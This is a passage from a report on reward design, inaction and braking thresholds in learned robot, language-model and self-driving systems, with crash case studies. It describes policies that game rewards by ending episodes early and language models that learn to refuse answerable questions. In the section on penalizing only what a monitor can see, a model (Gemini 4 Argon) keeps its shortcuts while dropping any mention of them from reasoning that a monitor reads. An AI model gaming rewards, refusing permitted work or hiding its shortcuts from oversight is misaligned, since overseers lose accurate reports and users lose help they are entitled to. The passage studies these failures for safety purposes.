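Another remedy is to make the system score higher when the patient survives. When Fox and colleagues adapted a trained policy to a new patient, they dropped the termination penalty and added 100 points to every reward. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also simulates diabetes, scales the termination penalty with the time left in the episode, so that ending early always scores worse.

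The same arithmetic may explain a failure in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), which trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target among pillars. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and a policy trained without an extra penalty for closeness to the pillars ended up colliding every time. The paper describes this as a failure to learn, but the arm lost points for its distance from the target and for every step, so an early collision would have limited its losses. The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars and continue, with a penalty for each step inside one.

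Ending all rewards after a crash, as one driving system in the previous section did, deters crashes only if the rest of the trip would have earned more points than it lost. In heavy traffic, with a large penalty for delay, the same rule could make crashing score better than driving on.

A system can also benefit from ending an episode when the score is positive. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied the video game Road Runner, in which a coyote chases the player's bird. Trained policies are known to let the bird die at a precise moment on Level 1, which makes the game repeat part of that level. They score more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

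The researchers counted every death on Level 1 as a catastrophe. A person watched the first 4.5 hours of training and blocked fatal moves, and an image classifier trained on those decisions then took over the blocking. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the rate without any oversight. The policy had begun moving the bird along the top of the screen into the right-hand corner, where the coyote caught it. The classifier presumably failed there because that position looked unlike its training examples. Correcting mislabeled examples for twenty minutes and then retraining cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

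A robotaxi developer could create a similar loophole by ending simulated trips whenever the car asks remote staff for help. If asking carries no penalty, training may produce a car that stops in a difficult intersection to ask for help.

### Standing still

Robots that guide visitors or make deliveries sometimes stop moving in a crowd. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause studied this "freezing robot" problem in 2010. According to their abstract, reproduced in nturobots' *Lab Meeting November 15, 2010 (fish60)* (2010), the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe once a scene is complex enough, and the robot either freezes or makes unnecessary maneuvers.

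*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk, because its planner has no model of cooperation. People in a crowd often leave no gap as wide as a robot, but they make room for someone who keeps walking. A planner that treats their paths as fixed finds no gap and stops. Trautman and Krause found that uncertain predictions have little to do with the problem, although uncertainty does add up in a crowd. If each of 15 pedestrians independently has a 10 percent chance of stepping into a path, the path has only a 21 percent chance of staying clear.

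In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this explanation in 488 runs through crowds. At a density near one person per square meter, a robot whose planner modeled how people and the robot make room for each other did about as well as one steered remotely by a person. A planner that didn't model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler method that reacts to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square meter. In these runs, the seemingly cautious assumption that people never yield made the robot more dangerous.

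These planners froze without any learning. Training can also lead to inaction. Knox and colleagues warned of this risk with large collision penalties, because standing still is often the first safe behavior a system finds. In *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019), a simulated ship would have scored zero by waiting at a safe spot, while moving risked a collision penalty of up to 2,000 points. The researchers therefore added a small penalty for every time step. They suggest setting it so that a ship exactly on its path, with no obstacles nearby, scores zero at a chosen slow speed, which they put at 10 percent of its maximum.

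However, a penalty for every step brings back the incentive to end the episode. If each second of waiting subtracts 1 point and a crash subtracts 200, a ship gets a better score by crashing when its expected wait exceeds 200 seconds. A designer who adds a per-step penalty therefore has to recheck the collision penalty against the longest wait the system may face.

A system can also fail to act while it keeps moving. The inspection robot in *Sight Over Site* (2025) often turned on the spot until time ran out, even though running out of time carried the same penalty as a collision. Its designers added a penalty for staying in the same small area for more than three consecutive steps. That is sensible for a robot looking for a better view, but it would push a robotaxi waiting for a stopped school bus to move too early.

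Collision penalties don't always cause excessive caution. *The One RING* (2024) trained one indoor navigation policy for many robot bodies. A small collision penalty of 0.1 cut the policy's collision rate from 7.77 to 4.03 percent and raised the share of trips without a collision from 47 to 61 percent. The reward already included a penalty for each step, so a robot that stood still would have kept losing points.

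In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), by contrast, a larger safety weight made the policy worse. The simulated car had to recover from a skid and avoid a collision at the same time, and it succeeded in 81.8 percent of trials under the original weights. The success rate fell when the researchers raised the weight on safety or stability, or lowered the weight on forward progress. They suggest that too large a safety penalty makes the car overly conservative, and that too large a stability penalty restricts the steering needed to correct the skid. Each variant had only 100 test runs, so small differences could be due to chance, but a designer can't assume that a higher safety weight makes a car safer.

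### When refusing to act looks like progress

Language models can learn inaction by declining to answer. Some developers train them with 1 point for a correct answer, a deduction of λ for a wrong one and zero for declining. The best strategy under this rule is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds:

λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 4, the threshold is 80 percent. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training can miss this strategy completely. Within ten training steps, their language models stopped answering questions they could still solve. The average reward rose toward zero as wrong answers disappeared, so its graph looked like steady improvement.

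Suppose the model answers a question with probability p. The training signal that adjusts p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent but only 0.0099 when p is 1 percent. If answering everything loses points on average, training first lowers p for many questions together, including the ones the model gets right. Once the model seldom answers, it produces few of the correct answers that would raise p again. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but the penalty's effect on p contains the same factor, so it also becomes weak when p is small.

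The collapse happens only if answering everything is a losing strategy and questions share some of the model's parameters. It may not be permanent, since a larger model eventually began to answer again, though the researchers ran that experiment only once. Their remedy is to make the model answer every question and state its confidence, score the accuracy of that confidence in training, and apply the threshold only when people use the model. A vehicle developer could similarly train the software to estimate the probability of a threat and leave the decision to brake to a separate rule. The software would then keep learning about threats even when the car rarely brakes.

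### Penalties for changing the surroundings

A designer can't list everything a robot should leave undamaged, so some researchers penalize any change to the surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as:

task reward − β × deviation of the current state from a baseline state

The baseline can be the world as it was at the start, or as it would be if the robot had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues compared such choices in small grid games. They scored the desired behavior 1 and the undesired behavior 0, and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

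In one game, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while a robot heads for a goal. The robot can reach the goal just as fast without touching the sushi. With no side-effect penalty, it scored 0.8. With a penalty for deviating from the starting state, its score fell to 0 under two of the three ways of measuring deviation, because it took the sushi off the belt. Eating the sushi would have been an irreversible change, so the robot reduced its penalty by preventing it.

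In another game, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns points for taking it off. Without a penalty, the robot scored 0.98. Some penalties are based on how far the world differs from one in which the robot never acted. The vase breaks in that world, so the robot is penalized for keeping it intact. Under several versions of this penalty, the robot removed the vase, collected its points and put the vase back on the belt. In both games, the robot did worse with a penalty meant to prevent harm than with no penalty.

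A third game tested how the penalty measured damage. The robot had to move a box, either by pushing it aside or by taking a shorter route that jammed the box in a corner. One measure gave every irreversible change the maximum penalty, so jamming the box drew no larger a penalty than moving it aside, and the robot scored 0. This is the same mistake as using one penalty for every collision. Measures that counted how many later states each move ruled out led to nearly perfect scores.

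Krakovna and colleagues avoided both the interference and the undoing by comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action. They point out that this fails for a car on a winding road. Doing nothing for a moment there leads to a crash, so the penalty ignores any damage that the crash would also have caused. They suggest a baseline such as following the road, but find it hard to define one that works for every task. This is easier for the designer of one particular vehicle, because "stay in the lane at the speed of traffic" is a usable baseline in most scenes.

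*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar comparison to harm. Designers first rank actions, for example by how drastic they are. A person suffers harm if the more drastic action leaves them worse off than the less drastic one would have. The paper measures how often this happens and how much worse the outcome is. If braking ranks above continuing, these measures describe the induced hazard fairly directly. They don't show whether a decision was wrong, since a car that brakes because another driver is likely to turn right adds to the count whenever that driver goes straight. An evaluator sees only one of the two outcomes and has to estimate the other, usually in simulation.

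### Penalizing only what a monitor can see

Training can remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault. Google reported a clear case when it released the language model Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Such models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes take shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the written reasoning too.

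*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

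If the 26 percent is read as an increase in the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A reviewer who checked only the wording would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts were about as frequent at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, which ordinary training can also encourage. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

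The result is unsurprising, because a model can avoid such a penalty and keep its reward by leaving out the words instead of giving up the shortcut. A vehicle developer creates the same problem by penalizing every deceleration above 4 meters per second squared to prevent rear-end crashes. A car can avoid the penalty by braking at 3.9 for longer or by swerving, and neither necessarily protects the driver behind.

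### Hazards that training rarely includes

All of these faults are harder to correct when the hazard is rare. Suppose a hazard occurs in 1 of 100,000 simulated trips, and each training update uses 1,000 trips. About 99 percent of updates will contain no example of it. When an example does appear, it makes up a thousandth of the trips in that update, which is 100 times its true share. The policy therefore gets no information about the hazard for long stretches and then an exaggerated correction.

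A policy can also forget a hazard it has learned to avoid. Saunders and colleagues showed this in the game Pong, where they defined moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. Catastrophes fell from 1 in 166 observations early in training to about 1 in 100,000 after 200,000 frames. But the policy kept attempting them, in 1.2 percent of games, although the penalty for each attempt was more points than a perfect game could earn. When the researchers switched off further learning, the rate fell to 0.3 percent, and to zero if the policy also always chose its most probable move. Continued training was apparently overwriting what the policy had learned about a danger it no longer encountered. Developers should therefore repeat their tests for old hazards after every additional round of training.

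Human oversight also takes longer when catastrophes are rare. A person needed about four hours to label 120 catastrophes in Pong while they were frequent. Saunders and colleagues calculate that labeling 120 at the later, lower rate would have taken 110 days.

Some training methods discard severity without telling anyone. One method that Saunders and colleagues used on the game Space Invaders converts every reward to +1 or −1, so no catastrophe can count more than an ordinary loss. Che and colleagues found a less obvious case in a popular method for language models, which generates a group of G responses and divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If only one response in the group is an answer and the rest decline, its adjusted reward is:

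+√(G − 1) if it is correct, −√(G − 1) if it is wrong

The size of the penalty no longer affects training. With a penalty of λ = 4.5, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 82 percent, but training pushes it toward answering whenever its confidence is above 50 percent. A designer who trained a robot this way could raise a hazard's severity from 10 to 1,000 and see no effect on rare actions.

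Because dangerous moments are rare, developers often overrepresent them in training, as Li and Okhrin did by replaying high-risk experiences. This provides more signal but can distort the probabilities the policy learns. Suppose 1 in 100 alarms in real traffic is a genuine threat, but developers make half the alarms in training genuine. If a certain sensor pattern is ten times as common with genuine threats as with harmless objects, it indicates a threat 9 percent of the time in real traffic but 91 percent of the time in the training data. A policy trained on these data would brake hard for objects that are usually harmless, creating a new danger for the drivers behind it.

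Developers can correct for this by weighting each example by its real share divided by its training share, which here gives genuine threats a weight of 0.02 and harmless alarms 1.98. They can also oversample by type of scene instead of by outcome. Adding more school bus stops gives the policy more training on a scene it needs to handle, while keeping the proportion of stops at which a child runs out realistic. Adding only the stops that ended badly would inflate that proportion.

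Limits on average cost can miss rare disasters too. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole distribution of costs in recent trials with a reference distribution treated as safe. If the high-cost end departs from the reference, training switches from improving performance to recovering safety. On standard simulated control tasks, this reduced both the number and the severity of violations during training, with little loss of performance. But the comparison uses only costs from completed trials, so it offers no protection against a crash that the simulator never generates.

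### Checks on a trained policy

A reviewer can start with the reward function by calculating what the system would score if it ended the episode now, did nothing until time ran out, or finished the task normally. The calculation should cover bad situations as well as typical ones, because a car that would score higher by continuing than by crashing on an open road may score higher by crashing in a traffic jam.

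Changing the rules of a test without retraining the system can expose behavior that depends on a loophole. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) did this with simulated robots that lost points for a collision but could continue afterward. When the researchers halted the robots permanently after a collision, the average number of sectors explored under one policy fell from 20.38 to 11.48. The average under a more cautious policy fell much less, to 13.61. The first policy had relied on recovering from collisions, which a reviewer could not have learned from its original score.

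The reviewer should also measure inaction separately from reward, since reward can rise while the system stops doing its task. Useful measures are the share of time a robot stands still with a usable path ahead and the share of solvable questions a language model declines. *Frozone* (2020) shows that developers can address freezing without retraining. It calculates where a robot is likely to get stuck among pedestrians and steers it around that area, while a learned policy still handles collision avoidance.

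A reviewer can look for induced hazards by rerunning a scene and changing one thing each time. If the car brakes just as hard after the reviewer removes the original hazard, it is responding to something else. If adding a close follower makes no difference, the policy has probably not learned that braking can cause a rear-end crash. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) makes such changes systematic by adapting the hazard analysis STPA to learned policies. The method divides a task into phases, disturbs the policy's inputs and actions in each, and feeds any hazards found back into the reward and the training scenes. On a simulated drone that had to navigate and land, it revealed possible losses that standard evaluation can miss.

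Developers should keep at least one measure of harm out of training, because the system can learn to evade any measure it is trained against. If the reward penalizes hard braking, a reviewer should measure how close following vehicles come. If a classifier blocks dangerous actions, a person should review a sample of the actions it allowed.

These checks apply only to the version of the policy that the reviewer tested, and versions from the same training run can differ greatly. When Fox and colleagues used the last version from each run, almost half of their insulin trials ended in catastrophic failure. When they instead chose the version with the lowest average risk on separate validation data, nearly a fifth still failed. They reduced failures to 0.07 percent by first rejecting every version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL during validation.

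Even their testing could easily have missed the remaining danger. A related set of policies failed in 20 of 9,000 ten-day trials, but in none of the first 450, which covered more than 12 years of simulated time. At that failure rate, a set of 450 trials would have no failures about 37 percent of the time. Shortening the trials from ten days to three cut the failure rate from 0.22 to 0.05 percent, so a reviewer who uses short trials may never see a harm that takes days to develop.

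## Deciding when to act on an uncertain threat

Even well-trained software can seldom identify a threat with certainty. A shape at the edge of the road may be a child or a trash can, and by the time the sensors can distinguish them, it may be too late to stop the car. A designer therefore has to decide how probable a threat must be before the system acts on it.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, B the harm that acting averts if it is real, and C the expected harm that the action itself causes. Acting is better when:

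p × B > C

Dividing both sides by B gives the action threshold:

p* = C / B

In an invented example, a car traveling at 45 mph detects something that may be a person stepping into the road. If it is a person, driving on has an expected harm of 90 and braking hard has 10, so braking averts 80. The harm that braking causes depends on who is behind:

| Behind the car | Chance of being hit | Severity | Expected harm of braking | Threshold |
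|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody close | 0.5% | 10 | 0.05 | 0.06% |
| A car three seconds behind | 4% | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| A car one second behind | 20% | 10 | 2 | 2.5% |
| A motorcycle one second behind | 20% | 60 | 12 | 15% |

If the object is a cardboard box, braking may avert a harm of only 1. With another car one second behind, the threshold is then 2/1, or 200 percent, so the car should not brake hard even if the box is certainly there.

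The formula assumes that braking is equally dangerous whether or not the threat is real. This is only roughly true, because a driver behind who also sees the person may already be slowing down. If braking creates a hazard only when the threat is not real, as with the Cruise taxi that stopped in front of the Prius, the threshold is C / (B + C). The two formulas give almost the same threshold when C is small compared with B.

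Thresholds for protecting people are often low. If the threshold is 2.5 percent, a self-driving car should brake for an object with a 2.5 percent chance of being dangerous, even though 39 out of 40 such objects are harmless. Passengers who had 39 needless stops for every useful one might well conclude that the system was broken. A low threshold also requires accurate probabilities, because software that can't tell a 1 percent threat from a 5 percent one will often brake when it shouldn't or fail to brake when it should.

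### How false alarms add up

A detector that works well in each encounter can still do more harm than good over many miles, because harmless objects vastly outnumber real threats. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles, always with a car one second behind, and meets 100 real threats. The designer can choose between four settings of the same detector:

| Setting | Real threats caught | False alarms | Harm averted | Harm caused by braking | Net benefit |
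|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 500 | 6,400 | 1,160 | 5,240 |
| Moderate | 95 | 1,000 | 7,600 | 2,190 | 5,410 |
| Sensitive | 99 | 3,000 | 7,920 | 6,198 | 1,722 |
| Very sensitive | 100 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 20,200 | −12,200 |

The very sensitive setting misses nobody but is much worse than having no automatic braking. About 3.2 percent of the sensitive setting's alarms are real, which is above the 2.5 percent threshold, yet it does worse than the moderate setting. It catches 4 more real threats but raises 2,000 more false alarms, so only 0.2 percent of the added alarms are real. A designer should therefore apply the threshold to the alarms that a change would add, because the share of all alarms that are real can exceed the threshold even when very few of the added ones are.

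The best setting also depends on where the fleet drives. If it moves to roads with only 10 real threats in the same distance but as many harmless objects as before, the moderate setting prevents 760 units of harm and causes about 2,020. Braking on the detector's alarms then does net harm, even though the detector hasn't changed.

### Uber's one-second wait

Uber's self-driving division tried to limit false alarms by making its cars wait before braking hard. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of its test cars, a modified Volvo SUV, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the software in unusual detail.

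Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 m/s² or a jerk (how quickly the braking force builds up or falls) above 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it began "action suppression", a one-second period in which it held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator in the driver's seat could also take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when this period began. Uber told investigators it chose this design because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary maneuvers.

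If the danger remained after one second, the software braked hard only when it could still avoid the collision within both limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than using maximum braking to make the crash less severe.

This sequence had a logical flaw. An emergency was defined as a situation that needed more braking than the limits allowed, and a car that kept moving toward an obstacle for another second would need even more. The software could therefore brake hard only if the obstacle moved or the software revised its estimate of the danger.

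The recorded data for the crash show how late the software recognized the emergency:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle, not moving |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle traveling along the next lane |
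| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle, not moving |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Suppression ends; the car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
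| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Whenever Uber's software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did here. Uber's operators had trained for people crossing mid-block and routinely encountered them, so the software was treating a common event as rare. No threshold for acting can make up for a probability that is far too low.

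The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction by her cell phone. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip, and she looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures as a contributing factor.

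### What earlier or harder braking could have changed

When suppression began, the car was about 22 meters from the woman, judging by its recorded speeds. Tempe police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². At that rate it would have needed about 21 meters to stop from 43 mph, plus the distance it traveled while the brakes took hold. The collision was therefore near the limit of what the brakes could prevent, but Uber's software did not allow nearly enough braking to prevent it.

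The limit on jerk mattered as much as the wait. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², longer than the time that remained before impact. If the car had started braking at once under that limit, it would have hit the woman at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, and the car would have had about a third of the energy it had at 39 mph. These rough estimates ignore delays in the brake system.

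Uber also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, where the slower car gave her time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the benefit, but a British track test with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle also produced either no collision or a much slower one.

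The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected more strongly to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. It found that this combination had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

The threshold formula supports that objection. Suppose hitting a pedestrian at 39 mph has a severity of 100 and hitting her at 23 mph has a severity of 40. Braking from 39 to 23 mph then reduces the harm by 60, even though the car still hits her. If another car is one second behind, the threshold for braking is 2/60, or 3.3 percent. Uber's rule in effect set B, the benefit of braking, to zero whenever the car could not avoid the collision, so no probability was high enough to justify hard braking. An objective that gives every collision the same penalty also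 wrongly assigns no benefit to slowing down before an unavoidable one.

Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. Of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, 25 were rear-end collisions, though the NTSB does not say how many followed hard braking.

After the crash, Uber gradually shortened and then removed the suppression period, testing the effect as it went. Its cars now braked hard even when they could only reduce the severity of a collision. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when the object was reclassified, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. Uber worked with Volvo to keep the factory braking system active. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms on a 45 mph road.

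Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software. This version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. With that much time, a car at 45 mph can stop before the point of impact by braking at about 2.5 m/s², a little over a third of Uber's braking limit. Better prediction would thus have let the car avoid a likely death without a violent maneuver.

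### Braking that made the road behind more dangerous

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers 1,194 cars that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind, which increased the risk of a rear-end collision. Cruise said this could happen because the software wrongly predicted the path of the vehicle or cyclist behind, the sensors lost precision at such close range, or the car reacted mistakenly to a supposed risk ahead, unrelated to the one behind.

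NHTSA opened its investigation in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car braked hard in response to someone approaching quickly from behind. Slowing down usually makes that danger worse. When the original hazard is behind the car, B can be negative, and then braking is wrong however likely the hazard is. Slowing down would have made sense if the planner predicted that the follower would overtake and cut in, which it might have, but the filing does not explain why the planner braked.

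By the time NHTSA closed the case in August 2024, it had data on 7,632 hard-braking events and had determined that Cruise vehicles contributed to 10 crashes, or about one crash for every 760 events. The event total includes all braking above certain limits, such as a rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so it doesn't measure how often the cars braked unnecessarily. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user (someone outside a car, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist). This is a good reason to include a separate row in a threshold table for cases where a motorcycle is close behind.

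Cruise told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly at a rate "much lower than a human driver", based on the available data on people. It also showed that software updates had made such braking much rarer. The agency then asked for a recall to close the investigation, and Cruise filed one for updates it had already installed.

Cruise's comparison with human drivers is relevant to whether its cars were safer than the drivers they might replace, but the recall report gives no rates that an outsider could check. The comparison also doesn't show whether the braking was justified. A car can brake unexpectedly less often than people do and still brake mostly for threats below the threshold that justifies braking, or when someone is dangerously close behind.

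The Tesla case involved many more needless slowdowns but no known crashes. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars braking for no apparent reason. Owners called this "phantom braking", and it happened while adaptive cruise control was on, including when drivers used Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. Tesla's separate emergency braking system was not involved.

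NHTSA closed the inquiry on June 29, 2026, without requiring any action from Tesla. The inquiry covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, including 1,182 that owners sent directly to the agency. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often on a sunny day with shadows on the road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. Some of the data coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

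NHTSA identified no collisions and described a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect. The size of the slowdowns helps explain the lack of crashes. Losing 15 mph over two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², roughly half of Uber's limit. In that time, a following driver who did not react at all would get about 7 meters closer, and a one-second gap at 70 mph is 31 meters.

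If one in 8,600 such events led to a crash, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing no crashes in about 25,900 events. The true risk per event was therefore probably lower than one in 8,600, if owners and Tesla would have reported the crashes. Some crashes could be missing from the reports, because a driver who runs into a Tesla has no reason to suspect phantom braking.

In early 2022, Tesla released updates aimed at reducing unnecessary braking, and reports of the problem later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but NHTSA also noticed that complaints rose around recalls and press coverage, so part of the fall may reflect fading attention. The risk was low partly because a driver could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, whereas a driverless car has to detect its own mistake and stop braking.

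### Between braking and driving on

Besides braking hard or driving on, a car can usually brake lightly. Suppose light braking averts a harm of 30 if the person in the road is real, and causes an expected harm of 0.2 when another car is one second behind. Light braking is then better than driving on if the probability that the person is real exceeds 0.2/30, or about 0.7 percent. Hard braking averts another 50 and causes another 1.8, so it is better than light braking above 1.8/50, or 3.6 percent. Between those two probabilities, the car should brake lightly. If its only options were to brake hard or drive on, it should brake hard above 2.5 percent. Adding light braking therefore lets the car respond to weaker evidence, but raises the threshold for braking hard.

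Light braking reduces the risk of being hit from behind by more than its lower force might suggest, because it gives the driver behind time to respond. Suppose two cars are traveling at 45 mph, 20 meters apart, and the follower takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the front car also brakes at 7 m/s², the follower hits it while going about 23 mph faster. If the front car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap never falls below about 14 meters. The brake lights also warn the follower that harder braking may come.

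Waiting for more evidence can also be worthwhile, but the downside depends on how much time is left. At 45 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 29 meters to stop. If the object is 60 meters away, the car can collect data for about 1.5 seconds and still stop in time. But a car that brakes immediately can stop at only 3.4 m/s², so waiting turns a moderate stop into a hard one. Braking lightly while the sensors collect more data avoids much of this downside.

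Once the car is too close to stop, every further delay increases the harm. Suppose another 0.3 seconds would settle whether the person is real, but would add 10 to the harm if so. Braking needlessly has an expected harm of 2. Waiting is then better if:

p × 10 < (1 − p) × 2

Waiting is better than acting immediately when the probability of a real threat is below about 17 percent. If the wait is a full second and adds 60 to the harm, the limit falls to about 3 percent. A fixed delay like Uber's does not vary with the probability or the time left, so it will be too long in some scenes and unnecessary in others.

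A system that monitors the traffic behind it can use different settings in different traffic. In the earlier example, the fleet meets 100 real threats in 10 million miles. If only one alarm in ten occurs with a car one second behind, and the rest with nobody close, the moderate setting is the best of the four for a fleet that must use one everywhere, with a net benefit of 7,332. Using the sensitive setting when the road behind is clear and the moderate one when it isn't raises this to about 7,530. This modest gain requires reliable measurements of the traffic behind, and errors in these measurements were among the problems at Cruise.

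One ethical objection to raising the braking threshold when someone follows too closely is that a pedestrian gets less protection because of another person's bad driving. With a car behind, the invented threshold is still only 2.5 percent, so the pedestrian loses little. With a motorcycle behind, it is 15 percent, and a designer might reasonably cap the increase. A better response is for a tailgated car to leave more room ahead before any threat appears, which makes it less likely to need hard braking.

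### The US tests for false braking

US regulators have written a limit on false braking into their standard for automatic emergency braking, which applies to new cars and light trucks. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* gives the text of the rule. It requires cars to avoid contact with other vehicles and pedestrian dummies in a range of tests, and it includes two scenes in which they should not brake:

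- A steel plate, of the kind that covers trenches during roadwork, lies flat in the lane. It measures 2.4 by 3.7 meters and is 25 millimeters thick.
- Two stationary vehicles stand on either side of the car's path, 4.5 meters apart, and the car drives between them.

The car approaches each scene at 80 km/h (50 mph) in daylight, with and without the driver braking. It fails if its automatic braking raises the peak deceleration by 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more above what the driver's braking alone would produce. A car can therefore brake lightly for a harmless steel plate and still pass.

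The tests can detect a system that reacts strongly to metal on the road or to parked cars, but they can't measure how often a car brakes falsely in ordinary traffic. In the hypothetical fleet, the moderate setting gives one false alarm every 10,000 miles and the very sensitive setting gives one every 1,000 miles. Both could easily pass a few short runs on a track. The tests also exclude rain, fog and overhead structures such as bridges, and the false-braking tests have no vehicle behind the car.

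Apart from its two false-alarm scenes, the standard favors a lower threshold for braking. A manufacturer whose system narrowly fails to stop for a dummy can make it brake on weaker evidence, and the two scenes may not expose the extra false alarms. The manufacturer would still face complaints and perhaps a recall, which gives it some reason to limit them. Drivers could do little to protect themselves, because the rule forbids manufacturers from offering most of them a way to turn the system off, with exceptions for situations such as towing.

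The automatic emergency braking standard, FMVSS 127, is due to apply to most new vehicles from September 1, 2029. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed moving this date to September 1, 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. The agency cited preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the change. A court challenge to the rule was on hold as of spring 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

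*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to everyone on the road. The group was especially puzzled because the government is also speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which rely on automatic braking. Almost all new light vehicles already have some form of emergency braking, so the main harm from the delay would be the additional crashes that a stricter standard could prevent.

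NHTSA has asked the public and manufacturers for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. To set a threshold from that data, the agency would need to know how many times per mile cars brake falsely, how hard they brake, and how often another road user is close behind.

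## Choosing a fallback when a vehicle cannot continue normally

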